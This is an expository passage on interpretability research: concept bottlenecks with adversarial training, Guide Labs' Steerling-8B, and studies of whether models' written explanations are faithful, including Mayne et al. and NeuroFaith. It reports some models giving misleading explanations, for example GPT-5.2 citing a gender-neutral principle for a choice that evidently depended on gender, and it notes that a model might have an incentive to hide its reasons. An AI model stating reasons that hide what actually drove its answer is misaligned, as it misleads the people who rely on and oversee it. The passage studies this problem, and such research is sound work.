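A few hundred concepts may be enough to classify reviews, but they cannot determine every word of a text. Sun and colleagues therefore added a second layer of unnamed features beside the concept layer in models that generate text. The output layer receives both, so its output can be independent of the concepts if the unnamed features contain the same information.

To prevent this, they trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed features, and trained those features to make the classifier's guesses uninformative. They then measured how well the concept scores detected a text's topic or sentiment, and how often setting one score to 100 and the others to 0 produced text of the chosen class. The table gives both measures as percentages, without and with this adversarial training.

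| Dataset | Classes | Detection, without | Detection, with | Steering, without | Steering, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 film reviews | 2 | 96.8 | 96.4 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 69 | 95 |
| AG News | 4 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 52 | 85 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 21 | 76 |

Detection was almost the same with and without adversarial training, but the scores had much less influence on the text without it. In that version, the DBpedia model's scores showed the right topic over 99% of the time but could redirect the text in only 21% of cases. Sun and colleagues describe steering without adversarial training as close to random. That is fair for SST2, but 21% on DBpedia is about three times the rate expected by chance with 14 classes.

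The improvement is strong evidence that the unnamed channel had been carrying much of the same information. Adversarial training may not have removed all of it, since another classifier might still find some. Setting a score to 100 also tests a concept's effect at an extreme value, which may be larger than its effect in ordinary use.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B is a model with about 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. The announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to the input, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives the score of a token y as

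score(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a residual that belongs to no concept. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and trained another model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. Steerling-8B learns these concepts from the labels and discovers further ones without labels.

Two parts of the output, the discovered concepts and the residual, therefore have no name in advance. In its software documentation, Guide Labs calls the residual a small correction term, and the technical report states that larger training runs send more of the prediction through concepts and less through the residual. Even when the residual is small, much of the prediction may come from the discovered concepts rather than the named ones. People have to name the discovered concepts after training, so the names are post-hoc interpretations,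 as with C-SENN's concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples, including a concept for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

To test its concept library, Guide Labs showed nine annotators only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts, and 55% of their responses rated the words as forming a recognisable concept. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The library's names, which a language model had written, averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for names of different concepts that were similar in wording. These ratings are good evidence that the names suit the labelled texts, but they do not establish what the corresponding scores in Steerling-8B measure, because Guide Labs produced the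 names before training the model.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges this difference with the example of a "sports" score that also contains hidden information about gender. The score's contribution would correctly predict what happens when somebody edits the score, but its label would be incomplete. Guide Labs therefore treats label accuracy as a separate condition from contribution accuracy.

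According to the report, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This figure and the interpretability results come from Guide Labs, and independent tests are hard to find. Outsiders can run the model and edit its concepts, but the company did not release the training code, so repeating the scaling experiments would be difficult.

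### Do written reasons help predict answers?

A language model can also explain its answer in a few sentences. If the model gives the answer first, the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. If the explanation comes first, the answer can depend on it, but the architecture does not require this.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. They had 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answer yes-or-no questions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models, acting as observers, saw a question and a model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The 7,000 similar questions came from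 real records, which in most datasets differed from the original record in at most two features.

If A₀ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and A₁ their accuracy with them, the normalised gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 30% of the errors (0.09/0.30), so the gain is 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. They varied more by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes.

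An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about the case. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. This comparison included the three best models of each family.

| Family | Gain, model's own explanation | Gain, another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
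| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage appears in every model family, too consistently to be noise. But a different model could provide around nine tenths of the benefit, so most of it seems to come from reasons that many models would give. The rest could also arise without introspection, since a model that tends to weigh age heavily may also tend to mention age without access to how it reached a particular answer. The other models also had not studied a record of the first model's past answers, which might have helped them just as much.

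Some explanations were much worse than average. For 5.8% to 15.1% of the questions, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the choice evidently depended on gender even though the cited principle was gender-neutral.

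Some errors were unavoidable because the models do not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that this randomness limited the possible gain to 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were about 35% for both, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average guarantees nothing about the worst case, or about a model with an incentive to hide its reasons.

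### Comparing reasons with internal representations

Good predictions do not show that the stated reason played a part in the computation. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) looks for the stated reason inside the model. Some of its questions require two steps, such as finding the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. If the model answers "Sweden" and its explanation names Ingmar Bergman, the method checks whether "Ingmar Bergman" can be decoded from the internal vectors the model computed while answering.

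For correct answers, the decoding method found the named intermediate step in 48.4% of cases for Gemma-2-2B and 68.8% for Gemma-2-27B. These figures cover only the 7% to 22% of questions that the models answered correctly. When the method did not find the step, the model may have gone straight from the film to the country, or the method may have missed the step. Even when the method found the step, the model may not have used it.

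For classification, Bhan and colleagues also removed each concept named in the explanation from the model's internal vectors and measured the change in the probability of the answer. On correctly classified news articles, an average of 54.6% of the named concepts mattered for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0% for Gemma-2-9B and 74.0% for Gemma-2-27B. This is closer to a causal test, and the results don't support the idea that larger models always explain themselves more faithfully. The published formula counts a concept as important when removing it *raises* the probability, which is presumably a sign error.

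The score also covers only the concepts that the explanation mentions. If an answer depended on two concepts and the explanation named only the minor one, the explanation would still score 100%. The test by Mayne and colleagues could detect such an omission, because observers would make wrong predictions when the unmentioned concept changed.

### The dispute over these tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the usual faithfulness tests do not suit written self-explanations. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a missing comma can change its answer. Deleting the words an explanation cites may leave the answer unchanged because the model falls back on general knowledge. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Altered or artificial texts can also contain patterns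 that a model exploits.

These objections are serious for tests that delete words and run the model once, but they have less force against the study by Mayne and colleagues, which used real records and estimated the effect of randomness for two models. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite that study but leave prediction by observers out of their discussion because, they say, it derives from faithfulness and plausibility. They also concede that an answer that stays the same without its cited evidence can be a sign of an unfaithful explanation. Using repeated runs and harmless rewordings as a baseline for the tests would address much of their criticism.

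More fundamentally, they claim that a language model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so genuine introspection is unlikely. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is some evidence against the strongest form of this claim, but that advantage could have other causes, as noted above.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions. For instance, a model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. This seems sensible because a doctor can check an argument against the patient's record whether or not it describes how the model works. But this approach doesn't help someone who needs to know why a model rejected their application. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they see usefulness as an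 addition to faithfulness.

### What the architecture guarantees

In a Backpack or a concept bottleneck, readers can recompute the scores for the next token from the reported numbers, provided the explanation includes any unnamed channel. They can also calculate exactly how those scores will change if they edit one sense or concept and leave the others alone. A written explanation doesn't allow either calculation. Even in a Backpack or a concept bottleneck, the calculations cover only one step of generation, because a different token changes the text from which the model computes all later scores.

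Both kinds of explanation need tests that change the input. One test keeps the named concept fixed and changes something else. In the restaurant example, better food lowers the "overpriced" score from 0.9 to 0.8 although the price is the same, which shows that information about the food leaks into the score. The observer test would also work for concept scores. An observer who learned that "overpriced" contributed most to a negative prediction would wrongly expect a similar review with a fair price to be positive.
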